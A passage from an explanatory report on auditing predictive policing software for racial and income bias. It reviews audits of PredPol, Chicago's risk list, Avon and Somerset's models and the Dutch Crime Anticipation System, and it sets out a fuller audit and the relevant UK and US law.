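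Fawkes and colleagues extended the approach to other metrics and to several data problems at once. In one test on a widely used dataset, they allowed up to 5 per cent of labels to be wrong and 5 per cent of the population to be missing. In the worst case, the gap in error rates reached the largest value possible. Across their datasets, demographic parity was the most robust metric and equal precision the least.

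Stronger assumptions narrow the range but can give false confidence. If analysts assume that the offenders police catch are a random sample of all offenders in each group, they will treat the false negative rate in the arrest data as the true one. This assumption is completely wrong in the first example, where the model flags every recorded offender and no unrecorded ones. It is also unlikely to hold for a real system if an address in a heavily patrolled district raises both a person's score and their chance of arrest. Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible, so that they can see which later ones affect the result.

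### Outside data and causal models

Only information from outside police records can show which explanation of the 60 and 30 records is right. If a survey put the recording rates at 60 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, that would imply 100 offenders in each group. But if each rate could be wrong by ten percentage points, group A might have between 86 and 120 offenders and group B between 75 and 150, so the auditor could not tell which group had more.

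*Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) combines American police records with the national victim survey. The researchers estimated how the chance that police learn of a violent crime depends on features such as the victim's age, any injury and the presence of a weapon, then used those estimates to account for unreported crimes similar to the ones in police files. About a fifth of violent crimes led to an arrest, and racial differences in arrest rates were mostly small once the researchers accounted for unreported crimes and the circumstances of each offence.

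This method can recover average arrest rates by race for violent crimes in which the victim saw the offender. It can't do this for most burglaries, because the victim rarely sees the burglar. It also assumes that crimes with the same recorded features are equally likely to be reported in the survey sample and in the areas the police data cover.

Researchers can estimate reporting rates without a survey by using duplicate reports of the same problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) does this with problems that residents of New York and Chicago reported to city agencies. Once one report shows that a problem exists, the timing and number of later reports indicate how readily people in that area report such problems. The study found large differences between neighbourhoods, which corresponded to social and economic disparities. Police might be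 able to use the method for gunfire, which many people can hear, but it would work poorly for burglary, which often only the victim's household knows about.

Causal models can help an auditor work out where a disparity comes from. The auditor draws a diagram with an arrow for each assumed cause, perhaps from race to neighbourhood, neighbourhood to arrest, and arrest to risk score. If the diagram is right and the data cover the important variables, the auditor can estimate how much of the racial gap in scores passes through each route. But different diagrams can fit the same police records, just as different recording rates can. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that researchers should state their assumptions about how society works, but they object to diagrams that hold the meaning of race fixed while neighbourhood or police contact changes.

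A causal model can also help a designer decide which inputs to leave out. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that dropping neighbourhood improves predictions of crime when, among people who are alike on the model's other inputs, living in a heavily policed area goes with more arrests but less offending. They tested this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending, and whether neighbourhood helped depended on the link they assumed between neighbourhood and crime. A police department could calculate the link between neighbourhood and arrests from its own files, but it would have to assume the link with offending.

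## What audits of deployed systems found and missed

PredPol's own founders, two news organisations, an inspector general and a national audit office are among those who have audited deployed police systems. Few auditors had an independent measure of crime to compare a system against. The auditors used whatever data the police would release or, in one case, data a company had left on an unsecured server. They also asked such different questions that a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

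### The Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles field trial has the strongest design, because the map officers used each day was chosen at random. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used the trial's arrest records to examine whether the software had changed whom officers arrested. Brantingham and Mohler disclosed in the paper that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

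The trial ran in three police divisions, at different times between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day the software and a human analyst each prepared a map of twenty boxes, and officers received one of the two without knowing which had made it. After dropping the days when no analyst was at work, the researchers had 249 days with the software's maps and 261 with the analysts'.

The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the software's map and days when they did not. The p-value was 0.70, meaning that if the choice of map had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 70 per cent of the time. On days when officers used the software's map, total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in Southwest.

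Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when officers used the software's maps. The software's boxes also contained more crime, so Brantingham and colleagues divided the number of arrests by the number of recorded crimes.

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, software's boxes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 | 0.009 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.34 |
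| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 | 0.75 |

Arrests per recorded crime were the same in the software's boxes as in the analysts' boxes in two divisions, and lower in Foothill. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise, so the software seems to have moved arrests into its boxes. That may still concern people who live on streets the software often picked. Comparing these rates also means assuming that police record a similar share of offences on every street.

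The trial could not test whether existing police practice was biased, because the researchers used that practice as the baseline for judging the software. Suppose Black residents commit 30 per cent of the offences in a division but make up 50 per cent of the people arrested, because officers stop them more readily. If the software does not change that habit, the figure will be 50 per cent on days with and without the software, and the trial will find no difference. It would also find no difference in a division where officers were perfectly fair. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their analysis does not show whether the arrests were biased. Their statement that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests" can therefore mean only that it did not make the racial mix of arrests detectably worse.

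Even that is uncertain, because a high p-value does not prove that two things are equal, and the paper gives no range for how large a difference the data could have missed. Arrests also made up only about 24,000, or 1.6 per cent, of the roughly 1.5 million contacts the Los Angeles police had with the public each year. If the maps led to more stops that ended without an arrest, this analysis would not have detected them. The researchers thought such an increase improbable but lacked the data to rule it out.

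Randomising by day also hides slow feedback. The software learned from crimes recorded on every day of the trial, whichever map officers carried. If its forecasts were gradually changing the records, both sides of the comparison would have been affected.

Crime fell by an average of 7.4 per cent with the software and 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software was better.

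Los Angeles police kept using PredPol until April 2020. The chief, Michel Moore, said they stopped because of the cost during the pandemic, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Campaigners told BuzzFeed News that their organising had ended the program. In October 2019, they had got 450 academics to sign a letter rejecting the thinking behind the algorithm.

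### Who lived where PredPol sent patrols

In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts to find out who lived in the places where the software predicted crime. PredPol made these forecasts for 38 American police agencies between February 2018 and January 2021. The Markup calculated that more than one in 33 US residents lived in the areas these agencies covered.

The reporters counted the forecasts in each census block group, an area with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. In each jurisdiction, they took the 5 per cent of block groups with the most forecasts and compared their residents with those of the whole jurisdiction. They also calculated the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the number of forecasts and each demographic group's presence.

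| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where its share was higher in the most-targeted areas | Median correlation with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 0.16 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 0.14 |
| White residents | 8 | −0.26 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 | 0.27 |

The counts are minimum estimates because the reporters allowed for error in the census figures. The clearest racial pattern is that the software seldom concentrated on white areas. The Markup gives more prominence to a count of 32 jurisdictions where the share of "Black or Latino" residents was higher. If a higher share of either group was enough, many places would qualify by chance, so the separate rows are a better guide. The typical correlations are modest, and the one for low incomes is slightly stronger than any of the racial ones.

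Some places were far more extreme than the medians. In Decatur, Georgia, a third of low-income households lived in two block groups that each received more than 11,000 forecasts in under three years. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted an assault at one public housing complex 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said Jacksonville had set up too many shifts and was receiving repeat forecasts.

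A block group is much larger than a PredPol box, so the reporters also looked at single blocks in 135 block groups where the population had changed little since 2010. In 89 of them, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block nearby. This would be true of about half if race and forecasts were unrelated, so the result supports the main finding, though it covers only 2 per cent of the block groups.

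One weakness of comparing forecasts with resident population is that the people in a forecast box may not live there. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts fell on the car parks of shops and sports fields in wealthier, white areas, and the method counted them as forecasts about the white residents nearby. In Piscataway, New Jersey, forecasts of drink-driving and traffic offences on main roads had the same effect. Both places were among ten that did not follow the general pattern, and a count of the people using those roads and car parks might have given a different result.

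The other weakness is that population does not measure crime. MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, replied that residents of areas with more boxes "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". This may well be true, but more reports do not necessarily mean more crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a 2012 federal report in which Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than others to report crimes.

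To look for effects on policing, the reporters then made more than 100 records requests, and 11 agencies supplied usable arrest data. In those jurisdictions, arrest rates in the forecast areas were about the same on days with and without a forecast. In all 11, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction, but that difference could have existed before the software was introduced.

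Officers may not have followed the forecasts, so we can't conclude that the forecasts did no harm when followed. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers logged visits to 129 of 23,760 forecast locations, or about one in 184, though the logs may be incomplete. Route Fifty's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) quotes a captain there, David Guarino, as saying he didn't believe the department had used the software "that often, if at all". Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed the forecasts on to individual officers. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most locations and more than an hour at a few.

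In Plainfield, the software's burglary forecasts had a success rate of 0.1 per cent, according to Route Fifty, so an officer who visited every box would have needed about a thousand visits for each burglary correctly forecast. That is a poor use of patrol time, but it does not show that the software did worse than randomly placed boxes would have done.

Thirteen agencies answered The Markup's questions, and 11 said they no longer used the software. Officials in only one, Elgin in Illinois, expressed concern about the racial and income disparities.

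### Chicago's list

Jessica Saunders and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a 2013 pilot in Chicago in which the police listed 426 people thought to be at the highest risk of gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. The listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers found no effect on homicides across the city.

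They suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, the list helped produce the outcome it was supposed to predict, and an ordinary accuracy test would count every such arrest as a correct forecast. The arrest figures would also fit if the listed people were more dangerous in ways the matching did not capture. The study did not compare the list's errors by race, and it covered a much smaller, earlier list than the one that held almost 400,000 names by 2018.

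Chicago's inspector general examined how the police ran the later version and found that its scores went more than two years without an update and that users misread them. An auditor could have calculated every fairness metric on the scores without discovering either problem. The inspector general also criticised poor training and weak controls on who could see the scores. The review came out in January 2020, about two months after the police shut the programme down.

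### Avon and Somerset, and Bristol

Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, ran its own fairness check. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, a 2026 investigation by Wilding and Burgess for WIRED and Liberty Investigates, describes it. The force had built at least 23 models to predict outcomes such as burglary, missed court dates and becoming a victim of domestic abuse. It released performance data for 13 of them, covering 2017 to 2024. The investigators also have a connection to the subject, since Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, is supporting a man's legal case over one of the force's systems.

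The force supplied a screenshot of what it called a "bias check app", which compared the average risk scores of white people and people of colour and reported no significant difference. Two groups can have the same average score even if many more people in one group score high enough for police to act. Combining everyone who is not white into one group can also hide differences, because a high average for Black people and a low one for Asian people could cancel out.

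Eticas, an auditing firm that reviewed the data for the reporters, objected that recording ethnicity in a monitoring tool is not the same as testing for discriminatory results. It called the force's failure to run more detailed tests by ethnicity, sex and social class "a significant omission". Eticas did not establish that the models discriminated. To do so, it would have needed each person's score, outcome and ethnicity.

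Eticas also found that most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people flagged by the burglary model went on to offend. The force replied that it had never used the model, and that its automated checks had kept producing scores from an old file nobody had deleted. If that is right, the burglary model's low precision harmed nobody, but someone reading the performance data could not have told which models were in use.

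The force does use a model in its Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people, but the model's results are mixed. According to data from July 2025, it identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags do not go on to offend. If 3,000 people offended, the model would flag about 1,000 of them and miss about 2,000, and it would also flag about 330 people who did not offend. These overall figures would be the same whether the 2,000 missed offenders were spread evenly across ethnic groups or were mostly white.

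The force says that it updates or switches off models with problems and that an expert reviews each one before use, but its safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. In 2016 its ethics committee advised that it "must be ensured that there is no bias", but records disclosed to the reporters show no discussion of predictive analytics after 2017. The force's website says that a dedicated ethics group reviews every data science project, but a spokesperson said the group had never met because no model had raised potential ethical issues, although such a group would normally exist partly to find them.

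Two models built with Bristol City Council failed in a way that no average score would have revealed. They were meant to identify children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation and drew on a shared database about nearly half a million people in the city. The sexual exploitation model was trained on anonymised data from the charity Barnardo's about 1,000 children known to have been abused. School absence and mental health concerns raised a child's score. The criminal exploitation model's inputs included free school meals and rent arrears. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned in 2018 that the variables in Bristol's work could be proxies for poverty.

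The police then decided to score children across five council areas instead of one. Talks about sharing data with the other councils stalled, so the force rebuilt the models using only its own records. Council staff then noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. In a 2023 review, the non-profit Social Finance called the risk scores the weakest part of the project but found that the underlying database helped child protection staff.

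The data that critics objected to also covered children who had never come to police attention. With only police records, the models covered only children already known as victims or offenders, which complicates the usual advice to remove variables that track poverty. But the original data had limits too. A staff member told the reviewers that girls drawn into crime "don't come up" because they don't fit the expected pattern. If no agency has recognised a child's exploitation, the child will be missing from the outcomes used to calculate error rates.

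Social Finance wanted to test the models itself but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. The council and the police had stopped using the models by June 2023, but neither could produce a record of that decision. Gary Davies, who led the project, says that staff never relied on the scores and that any harm was therefore minimal. Debbie Watson, a professor who has studied the project since 2022, believes the scores seriously affected some young people. Nobody can check either view without the code or a record of who acted on which score.

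Avon and Somerset Police now says it is looking for an independent party to review its models. Andy Marsh, the force's chief constable during much of this work, runs the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales. He says the college is examining about 100 AI tools already in use and will spread the ones that pass rigorous evaluation.

### The Dutch Crime Anticipation System

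Dutch auditors checked how the police managed their national crime map, the Crime Anticipation System, but did not test its forecasts. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed nine systems against basic requirements for governance, data, privacy and computer security. Three systems met all the requirements, and the Crime Anticipation System was among the six that did not.

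The main finding was that the police did not check the system for bias. They also had not carried out a privacy impact assessment, and they had collected more data than they needed, including nationality data the system did not use. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst*, the court's full report in Dutch, warns that uneven policing in the past would probably skew the forecasts. The auditors said only that they could not rule out bias. They did not compare the forecasts with who lived in the squares, a comparison The Markup had made for PredPol.

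The audit's finding that the police used no variables that encourage discrimination, such as nationality or anything derived from it, was probably too generous. Until 2022 the system used neighbourhood statistics on income, household make-up and social status, which can correlate with ethnicity even though they don't record it. The government said in November 2022 that the police did not use the count of "non-Western" immigrants listed by VICE (2020) and no longer accepted it from the national statistics office.

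The justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, kept the system running. Her written answers to MPs appear in *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. She said the auditors had judged 23 of the police's safeguards fully effective and most of the remaining problems concerned poor record-keeping. A government inspectorate had examined the code in 2021 and found it clear. She conceded that she could not rule out indirect discrimination and asked the police to check again for bias. The auditors had already called the police's response to their findings worrying.

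In a second set of answers, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), the minister said that the system relied mainly on reported incidents to avoid a feedback loop, and that the police were investigating to what extent incidents discovered by police had become mixed in.

This precaution was sensible, but it suits some uses better than others. In late 2022, 160 local police teams used the system for home burglary and theft, and 71 used it for nuisance by young people. What counts as nuisance depends a good deal on who is complaining about whom, and the minister accepted that reports from the public could contain bias. The Algorithm Register's official description, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, also lists the number of known suspects living near each square as an input. People become known suspects partly through police work, so relying on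 residents' reports would not remove police influence from the forecasts.

The minister also disputed the legal basis of the audit. She said the auditors had applied general data protection law when a separate act governs police data, and that the police did not need a privacy assessment because the map could not be traced to individuals. Even if she was right about the law, a privacy assessment focused on identifiable people could easily miss how patrols affect a whole neighbourhood. The police later completed a broader assessment of the system's effects on human rights.

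The police began to phase the system out on 1 December 2025. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius's successor, David van Weel, explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026) that the system no longer met current standards, that its exact practical value was unclear, and that fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. He also said that it had helped several local teams and that the police had received no signs of actual discrimination. That last point is weak evidence, since a resident stopped by an extra patrol would not usually know that the patrol was there because of a forecast. Van Weel's answers include no results from the bias check that his predecessor had requested in 2022.

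### What brought the failures to light

Calculations exposed some of these problems. Reading a few maps would not have revealed the racial and income pattern in PredPol's forecasts, and Eticas needed the performance data to find the low precision in Avon and Somerset. The Los Angeles trial gave good evidence that arrests had moved into the areas the software flagged. These results all came from comparing a system's output with something else the auditors could count.

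Documents and interviews were better at showing whether and how police used the output. Visit logs showed that Plainfield's officers had largely ignored their forecasts. In Pasco County, Florida, by contrast, deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people the sheriff's office expected to commit crimes, at least a tenth of them children, according to a Tampa Bay Times investigation cited by The Markup. A fairness metric calculated from forecasts alone would not capture this difference.

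Staff who knew the people being scored noticed errors that could not be found in the data. Bristol's social workers, for example, could name children who should have been on the list. Place-based systems have no obvious equivalent check, because no officer knows about all the unreported burglaries.

None of these audits compared police records with a victim survey or any other independent measure of crime. The Markup came closest when it cited national reporting rates, but did not use them to adjust the forecasts. The Los Angeles researchers had the best design, but they also counted only the crimes and arrests that police had recorded. The auditors could therefore show that a system was inaccurate, unused, badly managed or concentrated on poor and minority areas, but not how much of that concentration came from unequal recording of crime.

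None of the agencies that ended systems in Los Angeles, Bristol and the Netherlands cited a failed fairness metric as the reason. Los Angeles police cited money, Bristol's staff had stopped trusting the results, and the Dutch police decided that repairs were not worth the effort. Those may all have been good reasons to stop, but a department with the same concerns could still buy a cheaper or more accurate system that had the same racial pattern.

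## What a fuller audit would require and whether it would be enough

In Chicago, Bristol and the Netherlands, reviewers examined only part of each system, and only after police had begun using it. Researchers and critics have proposed checks that together would cover much more and would start before a department signs a contract.

Suppose a city's police want to buy software that marks twenty map squares a shift for burglary patrols. The city has two districts, Harbour and Hill, with 25,000 households each. Most Harbour residents are Black, and most Hill residents are white. Last year police recorded 108 burglaries in Harbour and 72 in Hill, so a forecast in proportion to those records would put about 60 per cent of its squares in Harbour. A full audit of the software would have nine parts.

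| Check | Document or data needed | Finding against deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Crime theory | Vendor's statement of its assumptions; forecasts from a simpler model | The simpler model finds as many burglaries with more even patrols |
| History of the data | Dates of misconduct findings and recording scandals | Many squares move when the auditor removes suspect records |
| Categories | Recording rules, call logs and case files | Officers downgrade break-ins more often in one district |
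| Outside measure | Household survey of burglary victims | Patrol shares differ from burglary shares by more than an agreed margin |
| Simulation | Working model and local reporting rates | The gap between districts grows as the model retrains |
| Officers' actions | Patrol locations, stop records and street counts | Patrols in the squares raise the stop rate for Black pedestrians more than for white ones |
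| Effects on residents | Randomised trial with repeated surveys | Burglary does not fall, or abuses by officers increase |
| Non-police response | Cost and results of better locks and lighting | The alternative prevents more burglaries for the same money |
| Power to stop use | Contract and the city's written rules | Nobody outside the police can suspend the system |

### Before the software goes live

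The first check, which Ugwudike proposed in 2021, is to examine the theory of crime behind a system as well as its data. She wants auditors to ask developers what they believe causes crime, what kind of crime control that belief encourages, and which groups their definition of crime exposes most to criminalisation. Developers would write down their answers during design, while they can still change the model.

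Near-repeat theory fits a burglar who weighs the risks and avoids patrolled streets, but Ugwudike points out that such a burglar might go elsewhere. Studies of ordinary hot-spot policing differ on how often that happens, so an auditor would have to count burglaries around the marked squares as well as inside them. If patrols cut burglaries in the squares from 50 to 40, but burglaries in the surrounding streets rise from 100 to 108, the city has prevented two burglaries, not ten.

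To measure how much near-repeat theory changes the map, the auditor could apply a plain average of past burglaries to the same records, since a developer's written answers can't show this. If both methods put about 60 per cent of their squares in Harbour, the disparity comes from the records, and dropping the theory would not remove it.

To test how much past police misconduct affects the predictions, an auditor with access to the software could go further than Richardson and colleagues by retraining it without records from periods of misconduct and counting how many of the predicted squares change. This test may matter little for a system that uses one recent year of burglary reports, but it could be the most important check on a system trained on ten years of drug arrests.

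The ALGO-CARE checklist from Oswald and colleagues covers the quality of each category. For burglary, the auditor needs to know whether officers record reported break-ins as burglaries equally often in both districts. Wu and Frias-Martinez did not separate reporting from recording because researchers can almost never get that information from a local force, but an auditor with a right to see call logs and case files could separate them. In the invented city, officers record nine in ten reported burglaries in both districts, so the system passes this check.

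The test against an outside measure is harder to pass. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012), a case study of measuring crime locally, warns that a department with strong community partnerships may see more reports simply because residents expect it to act. Suppose the auditor surveys half the households in each district and finds 100 burglaries in each sample, which implies about 200 in each district. Victims reported 60 per cent of the burglaries in Harbour and 40 per cent in Hill. Harbour would therefore get 60 per cent of the patrols, although it has only half the city's burglaries. Akpinar and colleagues found the same kind of shift in their Bogotá simulation.

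Even with this large survey, the true difference in reporting could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 34 percentage points. The survey also can't settle whether patrols should follow burglaries or requests for help, so the city would have to decide that before seeing the results.

The auditor could then run a simulation with the survey's reporting rates. The simulation should allow for deterrence and for officers' tendency to be more vigilant in places a forecast has marked, a point raised in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which models crime policy in Bolivia, warns that its simulation is no substitute for a field trial.

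### A trial in the city

Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks algorithms should be judged by what they do in the world. His 2026 book, *Algorithmic Realism*, offers data scientists a method for doing this. As he told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he once helped build a system to show the city of Memphis which properties needed investment. The city could not maintain the software and lacked the money to repair or demolish the properties. Green later studied tools that did well on accuracy and fairness metrics but failed in practice because their users misunderstood the output or did not want it. An example from policing is Plainfield, where the police seem to have largely ignored their forecasts.

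To judge the burglary software in this way, the city could have it mark squares on every shift but send patrols to a random half of them. In *Mano Dura*, Blair and Weintraub (2024) report a similar trial, which randomised military patrols across city blocks in Cali, Colombia. They measured the effects using crime and human rights data, surveys of more than 10,000 residents, and observations from civilian monitors. The patrols had no effect on crime while they lasted and adverse effects afterwards, and there was suggestive evidence that police officers committed more abuses. Soldiers on foot are very different from a police car passing through a square, so the result may not carry over to predictive policing. But the trial would have missed the harm if it had measured only crime, and only until the patrols ended.

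Recorded crime can also distort the results of a trial. Suppose the patrols are polite, trust improves, and Harbour's victims begin to report 75 per cent of burglaries instead of 60. If burglaries fall from 200 to 180, reports rise from 120 to 135. An auditor with only police data would conclude that the patrols had failed. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* gives this as a central reason to combine victim surveys with police data.

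Police records also leave out the people whom officers see but do not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show that if officers discriminate when choosing whom to investigate, estimates of discrimination based on those records will be biased. Suppose officers in the marked squares stop 40 Black pedestrians and 20 white ones. If observers counted 800 Black and 400 white pedestrians there, the stop rate is 5 per cent for both groups. If they counted 400 of each, the rate is 10 per cent for Black pedestrians and 5 per cent for white ones. Comparing these rates with those in marked squares that got no extra patrols would show whether the patrols had widened the gap.

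Where nobody can count passers-by, comparing officers may help estimate who was at risk of arrest. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* estimates the racial make-up of this group in Chicago and Seattle by comparing the records of officers who make many arrests with those of officers who make few. Black people were 56 per cent of those arrested but about 49 per cent of those at risk of arrest. The method needs a large department with many arrests, so it would probably not work for burglary patrols in one small city.

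The comparison with a non-police response builds on the Newark lighting project and on Loi and colleagues' preference for supportive uses of crime data. If spending $300,000 on patrols prevents 20 burglaries and spending the same amount on new locks prevents 25, the city has a reason to buy locks even if the software's forecasts are accurate and fair. The reverse result would help the software's defenders. Patrols might also deter robberies, which locks would not, so the auditor should count other crimes too.

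The last check requires only the contract and the city's rules. A city could avoid relying on a body like Avon and Somerset's ethics group, which never met, by naming an outside official who can suspend the software, listing the findings that require suspension, and letting the contract expire unless the council votes to renew it.

### The equality duty in Britain

British law already obliges police to do part of this. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the public sector equality duty, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The leading case on police software is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The judges saw no clear evidence that the software was biased, but ruled that the force had broken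 the duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to check.

The force offered several defences that a buyer of crime-forecasting software might also try:

- The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but said that the force could not delegate its duty.
- An officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, and that the check told the force nothing about bias in the software.
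- An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias, since about 98 per cent of both the correct and the false matches were white. But he did not know the race of everyone who had passed the cameras, so he could not calculate how often the software wrongly flagged people of each race.
- The force was only running a trial. The judges said that gathering the information was, if anything, more important before or during a trial.

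The equality duty applies to all of a force's functions, so the same reasoning should cover crime forecasts. But the duty would probably not require all nine checks. The Court of Appeal said it calls for reasonable steps and "does not require the impossible". A judge might accept a comparison of the marked squares with census data, and existing research on who reports burglary, instead of a survey of 25,000 households.

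The duty also governs only how a force makes its decision, so a force that discovered Harbour would get 60 per cent of the patrols for 50 per cent of the burglaries, considered this seriously and went ahead might well have complied. Somebody also has to bring a case. The cameras scanned Bridges in December 2017, and he won in August 2020 with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He knew about the cameras because the force used them openly, whereas a resident of a marked square usually cannot know about the forecast.

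### Federal law in the United States

American residents have lost much of their equivalent protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, as many police departments do. For more than fifty years, Justice Department regulations also barred methods that had a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, a rule known as disparate-impact liability. The department ended this liability under Title VI with a final rule in the Federal Register, *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025), which took effect on 10 December 2025.

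Private residents already could not enforce those regulations in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government could. Now the Justice Department says it won't enforce them against organisations it funds. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* explains that anyone who brings a Title VI claim must now prove intentional discrimination. That would be hard in the invented city, where the software has no race variable and the disparity comes from who calls the police.

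The Department of Transportation has since made the same change to its Title VI rules, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the Education Department had done so for schools. States that try to fill the gap may also meet resistance. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (May 6, 2026)* reports that in April the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law that would make AI developers reduce "algorithmic discrimination", including some unintended effects.

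The federal rule does not forbid police departments from auditing their software. According to the law firm Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, the change is in tension with the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which recommended that organisations with federal funding evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. A city council can also make an audit a condition of buying the software, which is probably now the most practical route for American critics.

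A police department that acts on an audit's findings may face a different legal problem. The Justice Department argued in the Federal Register that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to treat racial groups differently to even out results. The fairness penalty that PredPol's founders tested in Indianapolis used racial census counts to equalise patrols, so it looks like the sort of adjustment the Justice Department meant. Correcting burglary counts for each district's reporting rate would be easier to defend because it uses no racial data and aims to make the map more accurate.

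### Whether evidence of bias changes decisions

People can agree that a forecast is biased and still draw opposite conclusions. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about a crime-forecasting algorithm from the University of Chicago that no police department had yet deployed. Seven worked for community organisations, six were researchers, and five came from the public sector, including two police officers.

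The algorithm's developers had used it to look for bias in law enforcement. They found that when crime rose in wealthier neighbourhoods, arrests rose too, while in poorer neighbourhoods arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. They thought police with limited resources were putting wealthy areas first, and recommended distributing patrols according to need.

Some of the researchers Ziosi and Pruss interviewed agreed that the problem was how police allocated patrols. One said that poor communities were both over-policed and under-policed, because residents facing violence ask for more police. But the same researcher doubted that anyone needed an algorithm to reach that conclusion and, despite having a PhD, could barely follow how the developers had reached it. One developer did not want police to use the tool directly to allocate patrols.

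Others rejected the tool altogether. The leader of an organisation for people leaving prison, who had personal experience of the justice system, thought no software could be neutral in that system and that people who looked like him or her would suffer. Several community workers saw the bias as a product of segregation and disinvestment. One proposed asking how the same information could help build healthy communities instead of how it could reduce crime.

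One of the police officers denied any over-policing. "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be," he said. He wanted to use the algorithm, which could expose unequal enforcement, and thought AI could help the police present themselves as open and accountable, giving people more reason to trust them.

The interviews are good evidence that a finding of bias does not lead to any one policy. They are weaker evidence of what officials do with such findings, because the researchers asked people for their views and did not observe any decisions. Ziosi and Pruss approached 62 people and interviewed 18, of whom only eight had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm. Both researchers say openly that they oppose such tools.

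Their account of Chicago also includes cases in which investigations may have made a difference. The city ended the Strategic Subject List after critical studies, and it announced plans to drop ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, after investigators found it inaccurate and linked it to more unconstitutional stops. Neither case isolates the effect of the evidence. Opposition to ShotSpotter, for example, had grown after police killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo in an incident involving the system in 2021.

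Even an official who wants to act on an audit may misread it. De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, registered an experiment to test how well senior officers in Colombia's national police adjust for reporting rates. Officers choose which of two invented neighbourhoods to patrol and have a financial incentive to pick the one with more crime, reported or not. If the first has 40 reports at a reporting rate of 80 per cent and the second has 30 reports at 30 per cent, the second is the right choice, because it has about 100 crimes and the first has 50. Some officers also get advice from an algorithm that corrects for reporting rates, and others from one that does not. An auditor could give a city's commanders the same exercise before relying on them to interpret a victim survey.

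### Objections to a longer audit

Cost is the most immediate objection. In its rule, the Justice Department complained that organisations had to pay for impact analyses to find disparities they might not know about. At $20 an interview, surveying 25,000 households in the invented city would cost $500,000, perhaps more than the software. A small department could not afford that and might go back to a sergeant's pin map, which nobody would audit.

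Auditors can reply that the expensive checks need not come first. Reading the contract costs little, and if the vendor refuses access or nobody can suspend the system, the city can end the audit before paying for the other checks. Several cities could share a victim survey, which would also be useful for ordinary policing. A city could apply the same checks to any plan that regularly sends extra patrols to particular streets, so that the audit doesn't drive police back to unaudited maps.

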